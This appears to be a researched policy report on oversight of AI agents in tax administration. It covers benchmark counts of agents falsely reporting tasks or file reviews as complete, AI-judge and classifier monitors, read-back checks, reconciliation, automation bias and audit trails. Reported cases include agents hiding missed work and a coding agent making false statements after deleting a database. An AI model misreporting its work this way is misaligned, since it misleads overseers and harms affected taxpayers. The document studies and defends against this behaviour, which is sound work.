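If an agent fails less often, a smaller share of its success reports will be false, even if it admits the same proportion of its failures. Suppose the hypothetical agent that handles 3,000 adjustments a day fails on 2% of them and reports half of those failures as done. It makes 2,940 correct entries, admits 30 failures and sends 30 false reports. Only 1% of its success reports are false, but 30 taxpayers a day get a wrong answer. The low rate also makes the false reports harder to find, since an employee who checks 50 reported successes at random has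 about a 60% chance of finding no false ones.

### Weaknesses in the labels

The phrases sort messages fairly well. People who checked 200 of the labels by hand confirmed 92 of 100 false successes and 91 of 100 honest failures. But neither the phrases nor the score shows that the entry described in the closing message is missing from the records. Suppose a customer wants the cheapest flight, and the agent books the second cheapest and accurately reports that the booking "has been" changed. The run scores 0, the phrase matches, and Advani's method counts a false success. A manager would still want to know about that booking, but a check that only looked for whether an entry exists would pass it.

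Some failures may not be the agent's fault. Cao and colleagues report that a few tasks in tau-bench had definitions that left out legitimate solutions, so an agent could solve the customer's problem and still score 0. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Reviewers working with Barres and colleagues read sample conversations and found customer errors serious enough to block the task in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail conversations and 6% of telecom conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how far the simulated customers' behaviour differed from that of people playing the same role on tau-bench.

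Some of these faults raise the count and others lower it, and the size of the net effect is unknown. None of the runs involved a tax account or a benefit claim. The 7% figure is therefore good evidence that false successes are common enough to plan for, but it does not reliably indicate how many a tax office would get.

### A second test with simpler labels

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. The agent ends each task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. A separate program checks whether the apps' data changed as the task required.

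Of the 1,879 failed runs with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had the status "success". The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) are much older than those in the first test. Advani also used only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never wrote "fail", and left out runs that stopped without any status. The 75.8% is therefore a poor guide to current agents, but it does show that the pattern doesn't depend on a list of phrases.

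The two designs reported "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false. That is ten times the share in the customer-service runs, largely because the two designs failed most of their tasks.

In the AppWorld logs, agents that falsely reported success had typically made a string of calls that read data, such as listing past payments, but none that changed anything. False reports made up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest, so an office that checks only complicated cases could miss many false reports.

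### AI judges and word counts

A common way to monitor agents is to give the transcript to another language model and ask whether the agent finished the job. Advani tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several prompts. One prompt included a checklist for the judge to go through, and another left out the agent's closing message. Advani also gave three of the judges a version with the task's full specification, which the agent never had.

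The results are AUROC scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination of judge and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, scored 0.64.

The judges gave much lower suspicion scores to runs whose closing message claimed completion than to runs whose message admitted failure, although both groups had failed. Claude judged slightly better without the message, but the rest of the transcript also reads as if the task is going well. On AppWorld, where there is no closing message, the best judge scored 0.54.

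Advani got better results with much simpler classifiers, which count words and two-word phrases in a transcript, give more weight to the unusual ones, and learn from labelled runs which of them are associated with false success. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. On AppWorld, a classifier that counted the types of tool call instead of words reached 0.95. Unlike the judges, which relied on a general impression of what finished work looks like, the classifiers had learned from thousands of cases in which a program had already checked the data.

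Advani also reports that checking the most suspicious 10% of runs finds 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage because false successes were much more common in its test runs. The published precision figures imply that they made up nearly half of the judge's runs and about 7% of the classifier's. When half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only about a fifth of them. The difference in AUROC, 0.64 versus 0.83, isn't affected, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

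Based on the classifier's figures, employees at an office with 3,000 success reports, 7% of them false as in the benchmark, would review 300 reports, find about 150 false ones and miss about 60. The classifier would also need training on the office's own cases. When a classifier was trained on airline runs and tested on retail, or the reverse, its score fell to 0.69 or lower. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, the best version recovered to about 0.8. The office has to check the ledger to label those examples, and if it can do so automatically, that check is better than the classifier.

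### Reading the record back

Advani recommends direct checks of the data where the stakes are high. A read-back check is a check, separate from the agent, that reads the record after a write and compares it with what was meant. For the forgotten interest, it could work like this:

1. Before the agent starts, ordinary software saves the expected result from the approved request: this taxpayer, this tax year, one new entry of +$300 with the right reason code, and a balance of $300.
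2. The software also saves the account as it stands, with a balance of $0.
3. The agent does its work and sends its closing message, which the software holds back.
4. A separate program, with its own read-only login, fetches the account from the system of record. If the ledger posts entries overnight, the program waits until morning.
5. It compares the account with the expected result, and also looks for changes that nobody requested, such as a second $300 entry or an altered address.
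6. If everything matches, the software closes the case and sends the taxpayer a confirmation. If anything differs, it sends the case to an employee with both versions side by side.

A program that checks the agent's work must not get its expected values from the agent. If the agent misreads $300 as $3,000, enters $3,000 in the ledger and gives the program the same figure, the check will pass. The program also has to read the system of record itself, because a copy may be out of date or contain an entry that never reached the system of record.

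A read-back check doesn't show whether the adjustment was justified. If the interest belonged to the taxpayer's brother but the request named the taxpayer, the program will confirm the change even though the wrong person now owes $300. The check also misses corrupt success, in which the agent makes the right change but skips mandatory steps, unless the office has the program look for evidence of those steps, such as a dated copy of the dispute letter.

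### Reconciling a day's work

Reconciliation compares two independent sets of records for the same work. Accountants often do it with control totals, which are counts or sums taken from a batch before processing and compared with the results afterwards.

Suppose the agent's queue holds 3,000 approved adjustments worth $900,000 in the morning, and a program saves both totals. By evening the agent has reported 30 adjustments, worth $9,000, as not done, so the ledger should contain 2,970 new entries worth $891,000. The program counts the entries posted under the agent's login and finds 2,940, worth $882,000. By matching request numbers, it can list the 30 missing adjustments, which are all the ones the agent wrongly reported as done that day. The program doesn't need to read the agent's closing messages to find them.

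Totals can agree even when individual entries are wrong. If the agent posts one taxpayer's $300 to another taxpayer's account, the number of entries and their sum stay the same. Accountants guard against this with a hash total, which is the sum of a field such as the account number. This sum has no meaning in itself, but it changes if an entry is posted to a different account. If the agent swaps two taxpayers' entries, all three totals still agree, and only comparing each entry with its request will reveal the error.

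The comparison should also run from the ledger to the queue. An entry without a request means the agent changed an account nobody asked it to change. A read-back check would miss this because it covers only the accounts in the queue.

Both methods need a request with definite values, so they suit an agent that carries out approved adjustments much better than one that decides what a taxpayer owes.

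### The low telecom figure

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has a phone with 30 functions of its own, half for looking things up and half for changing settings. Advani hypothesizes that false successes were rare in these tasks because someone other than the agent could check the result. The hypothesis is based on one domain and 15 cases.

The phrase lists may also explain part of the gap, because they suit refunds and bookings better than repairs. A message like "your mobile data is working again" matches none of the completion phrases. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure was really a claim of success, the telecom share would rise only from 3% to about 21%, less than half the airline figure.

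The scoring differs too. Telecom runs pass if certain conditions hold at the end, such as the phone having a connection, whereas airline and retail runs can fail because one detail in a database is wrong. An agent can easily overlook such a detail, but is less likely to overlook a phone that still has no connection, because the customer keeps complaining. Telecom also includes tasks that the agent has to hand to a person, and a failed run that ends in a handover counts as honest under Advani's rules.

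The simulated customers were also unreliable checkers. *InfoPO* (2026) examined failed telecom runs and then rewrote the customer's instructions, telling it to look at the phone before answering and to stop only when the problem was solved. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) needed a similar rule for tau2-bench customers, because a customer can agree to a change and leave before the agent makes it. The last message may then be "shall I proceed?", which counts as an honest failure under Advani's phrases.

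The hypothesis would be fairly easy to test. Barres and colleagues ran some telecom tasks without a customer, letting the agent operate the phone itself, and compared success rates. Researchers could repeat this and count the false reports of success, and could also let airline customers see their own bookings. If false reports rose in telecom and fell for the airline, independent verification would be the likely reason.

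The explanation is plausible but not yet proven. Read-back checks are useful even if it is wrong, because they can find missing entries whether or not they make the agent's reports more accurate.

### Newer models

No one has published a count of how often models from mid to late 2026 report a record change as done when it is not. The closest evidence is about reading files. In September 2026 Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, Grok 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review a set of files short enough for each model to take in all at once. They used tool logs to check which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

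In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent missed at least one file completely. It still claimed a full review in 409 of those runs, and it didn't mention the gap in another 213. Together, these made up 80% of incomplete runs, ranging from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. If the agent reported a full review every time it covered all the files, slightly more than half of all full-review claims were false.

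Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. In a further experiment, six of the models had to share the work among subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent directs. They covered more files, but their reports on incomplete reviews were no more honest, and the Claude models' reports were less honest. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

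These rates would be too high as estimates for ordinary work, because the researchers made the tasks long and demanding after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The results are still relevant to agents that can read records but not change them. For example, an appeals officer who receives a summary of a dispute needs to know whether the agent opened all 40 letters or only 25.

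An AI model also judged the reports in this study, but it had an easier task than Advani's judges. Software had already listed the files the agent missed, so the model only had to compare the agent's claim with that list. An office that wants to use AI judges could similarly give them the ledger entries along with the agent's closing message.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of misleading final reports on coding tasks, including false claims that an action was completed. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool needed for the task was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonest behaviour and warns that the rates won't match those in normal use. The fourfold drop is still a substantial improvement, but it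 is the developer's own measurement and doesn't show how often Astra would misreport a ledger entry.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training is part of the cause, though they did not test this. Developers reward a model for work that looks successful. If the person or program assigning the reward sees only the final report, admitting that work is unfinished may score lower than falsely claiming it is done. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to this problem, and trained it on impossible tasks, rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

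There is little evidence from real use. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit made false statements after deleting a customer's database. Smyth and colleagues also cite a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour in that study, but this figure doesn't show how many sessions contained an inaccurate report. An office that deploys an agent can measure its rate of inaccurate reports in the first week by comparing each report of a completed change with the ledger, and each claim of a full review with the list of documents the agent opened.

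## Approval by people who rely on the agent's account

Agencies often answer worries about AI agents by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The IRS did so in November 2026, when Jim Clifford, who runs the office that checks returns for fraud, described its pilot of an agent for potential fraud cases. Machine-learning models already flag unusual returns, which the IRS compares with other data to find those with a high risk of identity theft or fraud. According to FedScoop, the agent would then organise the letters, read and summarise the pages a taxpayer sends back, "build a case" and hand it to an employee to decide. Clifford said that "making judgments" would always stay with people. He gave no date for deployment, but expects to extend the tool to other parts of the IRS if it tests well.

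As described, this agent drafts but does not post anything. But an employee decides whether to release or hold a refund using a file that the agent put together. The employee's review can stop the agent's mistakes only if the employee sees the relevant information, has time to check it, is willing to disagree with the agent and can change the outcome.

### What the summary leaves out

Kerry Thornhill gives a hypothetical example in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026). The IRS holds a woman's return while it checks her identity. She replies that she has moved, and sends a letter from her employer, her lease and a utility bill as proof. The agent reduces these to "address documents provided". An employee working through a queue reads the summary and keeps the hold, and the IRS notifies the woman that her reply did not resolve the concern.

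The summary is true as far as it goes, so an employee who compared it with her documents line by line would find no false statement. Yet the employer's letter may have been her best evidence, and nothing on the screen suggests that it exists. The chance of catching an omission like this is roughly:

chance of catching it = chance of opening the original pages × chance of noticing the gap

An employee who opens the originals in 10% of cases, and notices 90% of the omissions in those cases, catches 9% of omissions overall. The taxpayer can't make up for the omissions the employee misses, because she doesn't know which of her pages the employee read. Contestability points out that the published account of the pilot leaves open whether employees get the original pages at all, whether the IRS will keep the summaries, and how it would detect omissions.

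Smyth and colleagues found that agents missed at least one file in most of their reviews and usually didn't disclose it. People skip pages too, and an agent might still find a letter that a hurried employee would miss, because it doesn't get tired by the fortieth page. To test an agent on its own mail, the IRS could run it on closed cases in which staff know which page decided the outcome, and count how often the summary covers that page.

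Ordinary software can also reveal omissions. It can count the scanned pages, log which ones the agent opened, and show the employee any pages the summary doesn't cite. In Thornhill's example, the employee would then see the employer's letter before deciding. This doesn't help when the agent cites a page but ignores the line that matters.

Clifford also told FedScoop that the IRS is "99% accurate" at stopping attempted identity-theft refund fraud, but didn't explain what the figure measures. Even if the IRS blocks 99 of every 100 fraudulent refunds, it may also be stopping many honest filers, who are the most likely to reply with a lease and a utility bill.

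### The time a real check takes

Clifford presented the agent as a way to get work done faster than employees can do it. Much of that work is reading, so the agent saves the most time when nobody reads the pages after it.

The clerk in the earlier example makes 40 adjustments a day, or about one every ten minutes in a seven-hour day. If checking one of the agent's adjustments against the original documents also takes ten minutes, checking all 3,000 takes 500 hours a day, or about 71 employees. Doing the same work by hand would take 75 clerks. An office that wants to reduce staff by more than four has to make checking much quicker than doing the work, or accept that reviewers will not really check.

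Linking each figure in the summary to the exact line of the bank's report might cut the checking time from ten minutes to two. This could also improve the reviewer's judgement. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations generally made people rely too much on an AI system's advice, but reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more as output becomes harder to verify.

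The benefit of extra time alone is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, describes conflicting findings on time pressure and suggests that its effect depends on the task. An office therefore shouldn't assume that doubling the time per case would double the number of mistakes its reviewers find.

### Whether reviewers disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not flag. The experiments below mostly concern wrong advice, so they can't show how often an employee would notice a missing letter.

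*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the clearest of them, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

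| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. The gap in accuracy between good and bad advice exaggerates the harm a little, because it doesn't compare bad advice with reading unaided. But a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping*, did have an unaided baseline, and wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it. Correct recommendations made an accurate decision about ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.

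The suggestions in the mammogram study were single grades, whereas a language model writes fluent paragraphs, which may be more persuasive. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with physicians and GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult the model if they wished. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's suggestions for one group but not the other. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted it. Those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the model.

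However, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found no automation bias in four studies, though it did find it in nine. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias had experts do tasks from their own jobs, and three others with that design found only weak bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check.

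*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* is closer to the IRS pilot, because the chatbot prepared cases for specialists who then saw real patients. A classifier trained to distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues without the chatbot did little better than chance, which suggests that the specialists didn't copy its assessments. But they could question the patient again, while an IRS employee has only a file. The similarity of the notes also doesn't show what the specialists would have done if the chatbot had left something out.

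At the IRS, experienced employees would decide real cases, which should make them more resistant than online workers. The radiologists and physicians were also experts, though no patient's care depended on their answers. None of these studies tested tax examiners, so the IRS can't assume either result.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research which found that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance. An IRS employee could read the taxpayer's pages and record a provisional decision before opening the agent's summary. Doing this in every case would use up the time the agent saves, but doing it in one case out of 20, chosen at random, would take much less time and would show how often the summary changes people's minds, and in which direction.

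### Whether approval controls what happens

An employee who disagrees with the agent may still be unable to change the outcome. Suppose the fraud-case screen offers only "release" and "keep hold", and undecided cases stay on hold. An employee who is unsure and wants to ask the taxpayer another question can't do so from this screen, so the case stays on hold. Employees need a way to send cases back, and the authority to do so without being penalized for missing the day's target.

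Approval also fails when the software does something other than what the reviewer approved. Banks have long experience of this problem because they use separation of duties, which prevents any one person from completing a sensitive transaction alone. One employee enters the payment, another checks it against the instructions, and a third gives final approval if the payment is large or unusual. These steps make theft harder, since a thief needs an accomplice, and give colleagues a chance to catch honest typing mistakes.

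In a case that did not involve AI, Citibank sent out almost $900 million by mistake on 11 August 2020, even though the payment had gone through three people, according to the trial judge in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (Furman, 2021).

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. That day it had to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, while a few of them exchanged their shares of the loan for shares of a different loan. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's payment program, Flexcube, was to enter the whole loan as repaid and send the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that it would stay in the bank.

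Flexcube sent payments out of the bank unless someone overrode the default. According to the manual, staff had to enter the wash account in the FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL fields to hold back the principal. The employee who entered the payment filled in only PRINCIPAL. He and the two colleagues who reviewed the payment believed that this was enough.

1. At 5:45 p.m. the first employee emailed the second that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the lenders.
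2. The second reviewed the entry, agreed, and repeated this account in an email to the senior manager who had to approve it.
3. The manager replied: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."
4. Flexcube then warned the second employee that funds would leave the bank, but gave no amount. He expected the interest to leave, so he clicked "yes".
5. At 6:53 p.m. the first employee sent him screenshots that listed $894 million in principal as paid. The first employee saw nothing wrong, because he thought it had gone to the wash account.

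The second employee approved the payment in the evening, with the entry in front of him. He found the mistake the next morning, during a routine comparison of the previous day's incoming and outgoing money. The comparison exposed the mistake because it didn't depend on what he believed about the three fields.

Citibank could have made a similar comparison before it sent the money. At about 5:30 p.m. it had sent each lender a statement of the interest due. One lender's statement listed $29,544.59, but the bank then sent that lender $3,411,436.99. Revlon had supplied only the $7.8 million for interest, so a program that compared the money received with the outgoing payments would have found an $894 million difference.

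The manager at first blamed Flexcube. Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 that afternoon. About 200 lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment firms, which managed the loan for another 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. Revlon was in deep financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so full repayment was a windfall for the lenders.

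New York law normally requires people to return money sent to them by mistake. An exception lets a creditor keep a payment that settles a real debt if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. In February 2021 Furman ruled that this exception let the lenders keep the money. In September 2022, in *In Re: Citibank August 11, 2020*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit vacated his judgment and sent the case back. It held that the firms had notice of the mistake, and that the lenders weren't entitled to repayment yet because the loan had three more years to run. None of the firms had called Citibank or Revlon to ask about the payment.

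Citibank found the error in about 15 hours but needed two years and an appeal to establish its claim to the money. Meanwhile, banks started adding clauses about mistaken payments to their loan agreements, according to *Second Circuit Determines Agent's Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders* by the law firm Vinson & Elkins.

### Three people with the same mistaken belief

A little arithmetic shows how much a shared belief weakens approval. Suppose two reviewers each miss one error in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Now suppose a fifth of errors come from a belief that both of them share, and that they always miss those:

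share missed = 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.01) = 0.208, or about 21%

A third reviewer with the same belief lowers this only to about 20%. A person who has read the manual, or a program that compares two independent figures, would help much more.

An agent's explanation can lead a reviewer to share its mistaken belief. If the agent reports that a $300 adjustment is ready and the reviewer reads only that message, the approval is not an independent check. The approval screen should show the values that the tool will send and the balance before and after the change. Ordinary software should generate the screen from the pending tool call and then ensure that exactly those values go to the database. In the Revlon case, such a screen would have shown the senior manager that about $902 million was going to leave the bank.

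Some offices may want a second AI agent to do the checking, since it could read every original page in little time. But *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. Preventing such claims from changing the verdict also removed some helpful corrections, so telling the second agent to ignore everything the first one wrote could do the same. A sensible compromise is to have the second agent reach its own result from the original documents before the two results are compared. If both agents use the same model, they may still misread the same letter, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the result is correct.

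### How false reports reach managers

Managers rarely read an agent's closing messages. They see a count of closed cases, which goes into backlog figures, staffing plans and sometimes answers to legislators.

In the earlier example, an agent that handled 3,000 adjustments a day wrongly reported 30 of them as done. If nobody reconciles the reports with the ledger, after 250 working days the office has 7,500 closed cases that still need work. One clerk handling 40 a day would need about 188 days to clear them. Some of the taxpayers will write in again, and the office may log their letters as new cases. The monthly report then shows the agent clearing almost every case while demand rises, which looks like a reason to give it more work.

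An error of 1% would not badly mislead a manager about the office as a whole. Poor definitions and broken measurements can mislead the manager far more, as TIGTA, the IRS's watchdog, found in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). The audit covered the chat services of the office that collects overdue tax. Taxpayers start with a chatbot, which gives preprogrammed answers and uses no generative AI, and can then chat with an employee. If the taxpayer has proved her identity, the employee can take some actions on her account, such as setting up a payment plan.

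The IRS's reports showed one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed only three. IRS technicians thought employees were leaving finished chats open, inflating the time per chat and the number of chats in progress. The contractor and the IRS were still looking for the cause in December 2025.

Employees should give each chat one code that records how it ended. For 2023 and 2024 there were 635,684 codes but only 613,056 chats, because employees entered several codes for some chats and none for others. Managers knew the totals disagreed but didn't find out why.

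The code for success, "resolved or deflected", covered both taxpayers who got an answer and taxpayers whom the employee referred to another part of the IRS. Cohn (2026), in *IRS referrals get bogged down*, reports that the agency's referral process can delay or lose inquiries. A chat coded as a success might therefore involve a taxpayer who never got an answer.

Even with this generous definition, TIGTA counted 290,181 chats as resolved and 345,503 as unresolved, a resolution rate of 46%. The unresolved chats include 136,838 that taxpayers abandoned before they reached an employee. The IRS excludes these when it analyses performance, which raises the rate to 58% although no more taxpayers got an answer. Both percentages are approximate because of the faulty codes.

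The chatbot asked taxpayers whether its information had helped and thanked them for their feedback, but the IRS didn't collect or review the answers. The agency also hadn't surveyed live-chat users since September 2022.

Managers still made claims and decisions about live chat without reliable data. A 2023 IRS plan said new live-chat features had saved time for taxpayers and employees, and an internal review that year credited chatbots with reducing demand for telephone help. TIGTA found that the IRS couldn't substantiate either claim. In June 2025 the agency made live chat permanent without having assessed whether it worked. By July the number of employees answering chats had fallen from 159 to 127. TIGTA links that fall to wider government staff cuts, not to the chat figures, but managers had no reliable way to tell how it affected the service. The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations,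 including checks on the data and a limit of one code per chat.

Wrong figures can also reach legislators, as HMRC's inflated count of wrongly suspended families did. A correct figure can mislead if it covers only a good month. The IRS's "level of service" measures how many callers get through to an employee. According to Accounting Today's *IRS inaccurately reported short wait times*, it was 92% on the main account lines in January 2024 and 48% in June. TIGTA recommended that the IRS publicise figures for the whole year. The IRS refused, saying the measure doesn't show what taxpayers experience.

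An office that uses agents can avoid part of this problem by counting finished work from the ledger rather than from status codes, whether a person or an agent enters the codes. When the ledger can't show whether a taxpayer got an answer, as with a chat, someone has to ask the taxpayer or read a sample of the chats.

### How to spend the reviewers' hours

An office with limited staff can approve every change, approve only the risky ones, or let the agent work and check a sample afterwards. The table compares these options for the agent that makes 3,000 changes a day, 30 of them wrong. It assumes that a full check against the original documents takes ten minutes and catches 80% of wrong entries, while a glance at the agent's summary takes 30 seconds and catches 20%. The 20% is about what the least experienced radiologists managed when given wrong suggestions.

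| Method | Changes checked a day | Reviewer hours a day | Wrong entries caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything after a full check | 3,000 | 500 | 24, before posting |
| Approve everything from the summary | 3,000 | 25 | 6, before posting |
| Fully check the riskiest 10% before approval | 300 | 50 | 12, before posting, if that tenth contains half the errors |
| Fully check a random sample of finished work | 100 | 17 | About 1, after posting |

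On these assumptions, approving everything from the summary catches as many errors per hour as approval by risk. But it catches only errors visible in the summary, so it would miss nearly every omission. It also puts an employee's name on the 24 wrong entries that get through, which makes them look better supported than they are.

When the level of review depends on a case's risk, the office needs a reliable way to sort cases. The agent's own confidence is a poor guide, because an agent that has misread a letter may be just as confident as one that has read it correctly. Ordinary software can sort cases by facts that don't depend on the agent's judgement, such as the amount, a new bank account, a taxpayer who disputes the change, or pages that the summary doesn't cite. The office should also fully check a random sample of low-risk cases to find out what the sorting misses.

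Sampling finished work catches few errors, but it is the cheapest way to estimate how many there are. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 calls to two sets of IRS telephone lines. Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service* reports that 52 of the callers, or 26%, did not get good service. The lines had received 3.8 million calls in three months, so TIGTA estimated that about a million taxpayers had poor service. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the estimate would still be at least three-quarters of a million people.

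Two hundred cases are enough to reliably detect a problem that affects a quarter of callers, but not a rare one. If 1% of an agent's entries are wrong, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. If an office checks n random cases and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ n. To conclude with that confidence that the rate is below 1%, it needs 300 cases without errors, and for 0.1% it needs 3,000. These figures assume that the reviewers notice every error in the sample.

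The office can measure how many mistakes reviewers notice by adding cases with known mistakes to the approval queue, including some in which the summary omits a decisive page. It can have the software block these cases from posting even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers approve 15 of 20 such cases, their approval stops only a quarter of mistakes like those, and the office should use that rate when it judges the agent's authority level. For the IRS pilot, the most useful test case would be one in which the taxpayer enclosed a letter that clears her but the summary omits it.

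## What an audit trail must record, and who can trust it

Some wrong changes will get past any reviewer. When a taxpayer disputes one six months later, the employee who approved it may have left and the supplier may have replaced the model. The office then depends on what it recorded at the time. An audit trail is a protected record of who changed what, when, on whose authority, and what the earlier value was. It is protected if the people and programs that make the changes can't edit or delete its entries.

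### Records that resemble an audit trail

Offices that use agents usually have other records that look similar.

| Record | What it contains | What produces it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging log | Errors, timeouts and other technical events | Any program, in as much detail as its developers chose | Finding out why software failed |
| Transcript | The text the model received and generated, with its tool calls and the replies | The software that runs the agent | Seeing how the agent arrived at a tool call |
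| Explanation | Reasons for a decision, in prose | The model, often after the event | Giving a reviewer a claim to check |
| Audit trail | Each change, with its authority and its old and new values | Ideally the system that makes the change | Establishing what happened to an account |

Programmers may cut the detail in a debugging log, or delete the log after a month to save space. A transcript is more useful, but it can only show that the agent called the `post_adjustment` tool with an amount of $300 and got the reply "OK", not what the ledger contained afterwards.

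The agent's explanation is the weakest evidence of the four, because an agent that has misread a letter will probably give its misreading as the reason.

### An entry for a changed refund

Take the taxpayer from the earlier example, who owes $5,000 in tax and has had $6,200 withheld from her pay. Suppose that before her $1,200 refund goes out, her employer sends a corrected wage statement showing that it withheld $6,500. An agent proposes a refund of $1,500, and an employee approves it. A complete entry could look like this:

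| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213; 16 March 2026, 10:02:07 |
| Account and item | Taxpayer 4417, tax year 2025, pending refund |
| Old value | $1,200, based on $6,200 withheld |
| New value | $1,500, based on $6,500 withheld |
| Agent and model | Refund agent 3.2, with the exact model version and instruction set 12; login `agent-refunds` |
| Authority | Rule 8: a corrected wage statement replaces the original; request 20931 |
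| Data read | Scan 77120 of the corrected statement; the account as it stood at 09:41 |
| Approval | Employee 381 at 10:01, who saw both values and the scan |
| Database confirmation | Transaction 90155 committed; pending refund is $1,500 |
| Link to the previous entry | Fingerprint of entry 48,212 |

The authority and the approval are separate fields because either can be faulty when the other is sound. If rule 8 is wrong, the office has to review every change that relied on it, whereas if employee 381 was approving changes without checking them, it has to review only the ones she approved.

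The version numbers serve a similar purpose. If the office discovers in June that one model version often misreads a 7 as a 1, it can list every entry that version made. If the field contained only "AI agent", the office would have to search the whole year's work.

The software should fill in the data-read field from its log of what it delivered to the agent, because the agent's own list of sources may include pages it never opened. The agent also needs its own login. If it works under an employee's login, the trail will attribute to her changes she has never seen.

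The audit trail must also record refused requests. If an agent tries ten times to change a taxpayer's bank account and the database refuses each time, the account stays correct, but a security officer would want to know about the attempts.

### How a hash chain reveals later changes

A hash function turns any text into a short value that acts as a fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used one, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before:

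fingerprint of entry n = hash(fingerprint of entry n − 1, content of entry n)

In a simplified version of this method, the fingerprint starts at 0. Each entry's fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 3, adding the entry's amount, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 997.

| Entry | Amount | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 becomes $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
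| 1 | $1,200 | 203 | 203 |
| 2 | $300 | 909 | 639 |
| 3 | $450 | 186 | 373 |

If someone changes $300 to $30 and nothing else, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint of 909. If they also replace 909 with 639, entry 3 no longer matches. They have to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change.

An administrator who controls the whole table can alter an entry and recalculate the chain. The office should therefore regularly give the latest fingerprint to a party outside his control, such as an external auditor or a public timestamping service. The recalculated chain will not match that outside copy. The copy also reveals whether he has deleted the newest entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain with no visible fault.

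The chain protects only what goes into the fingerprint. In *Hearsay*, a study of the records that AI agents leave behind, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a log whose fingerprints covered each entry's content and position but not its time, so an administrator with enough access could have changed the time without breaking the chain. They note that this is easy to fix, but an office has to know to ask whether the fingerprints cover the time.

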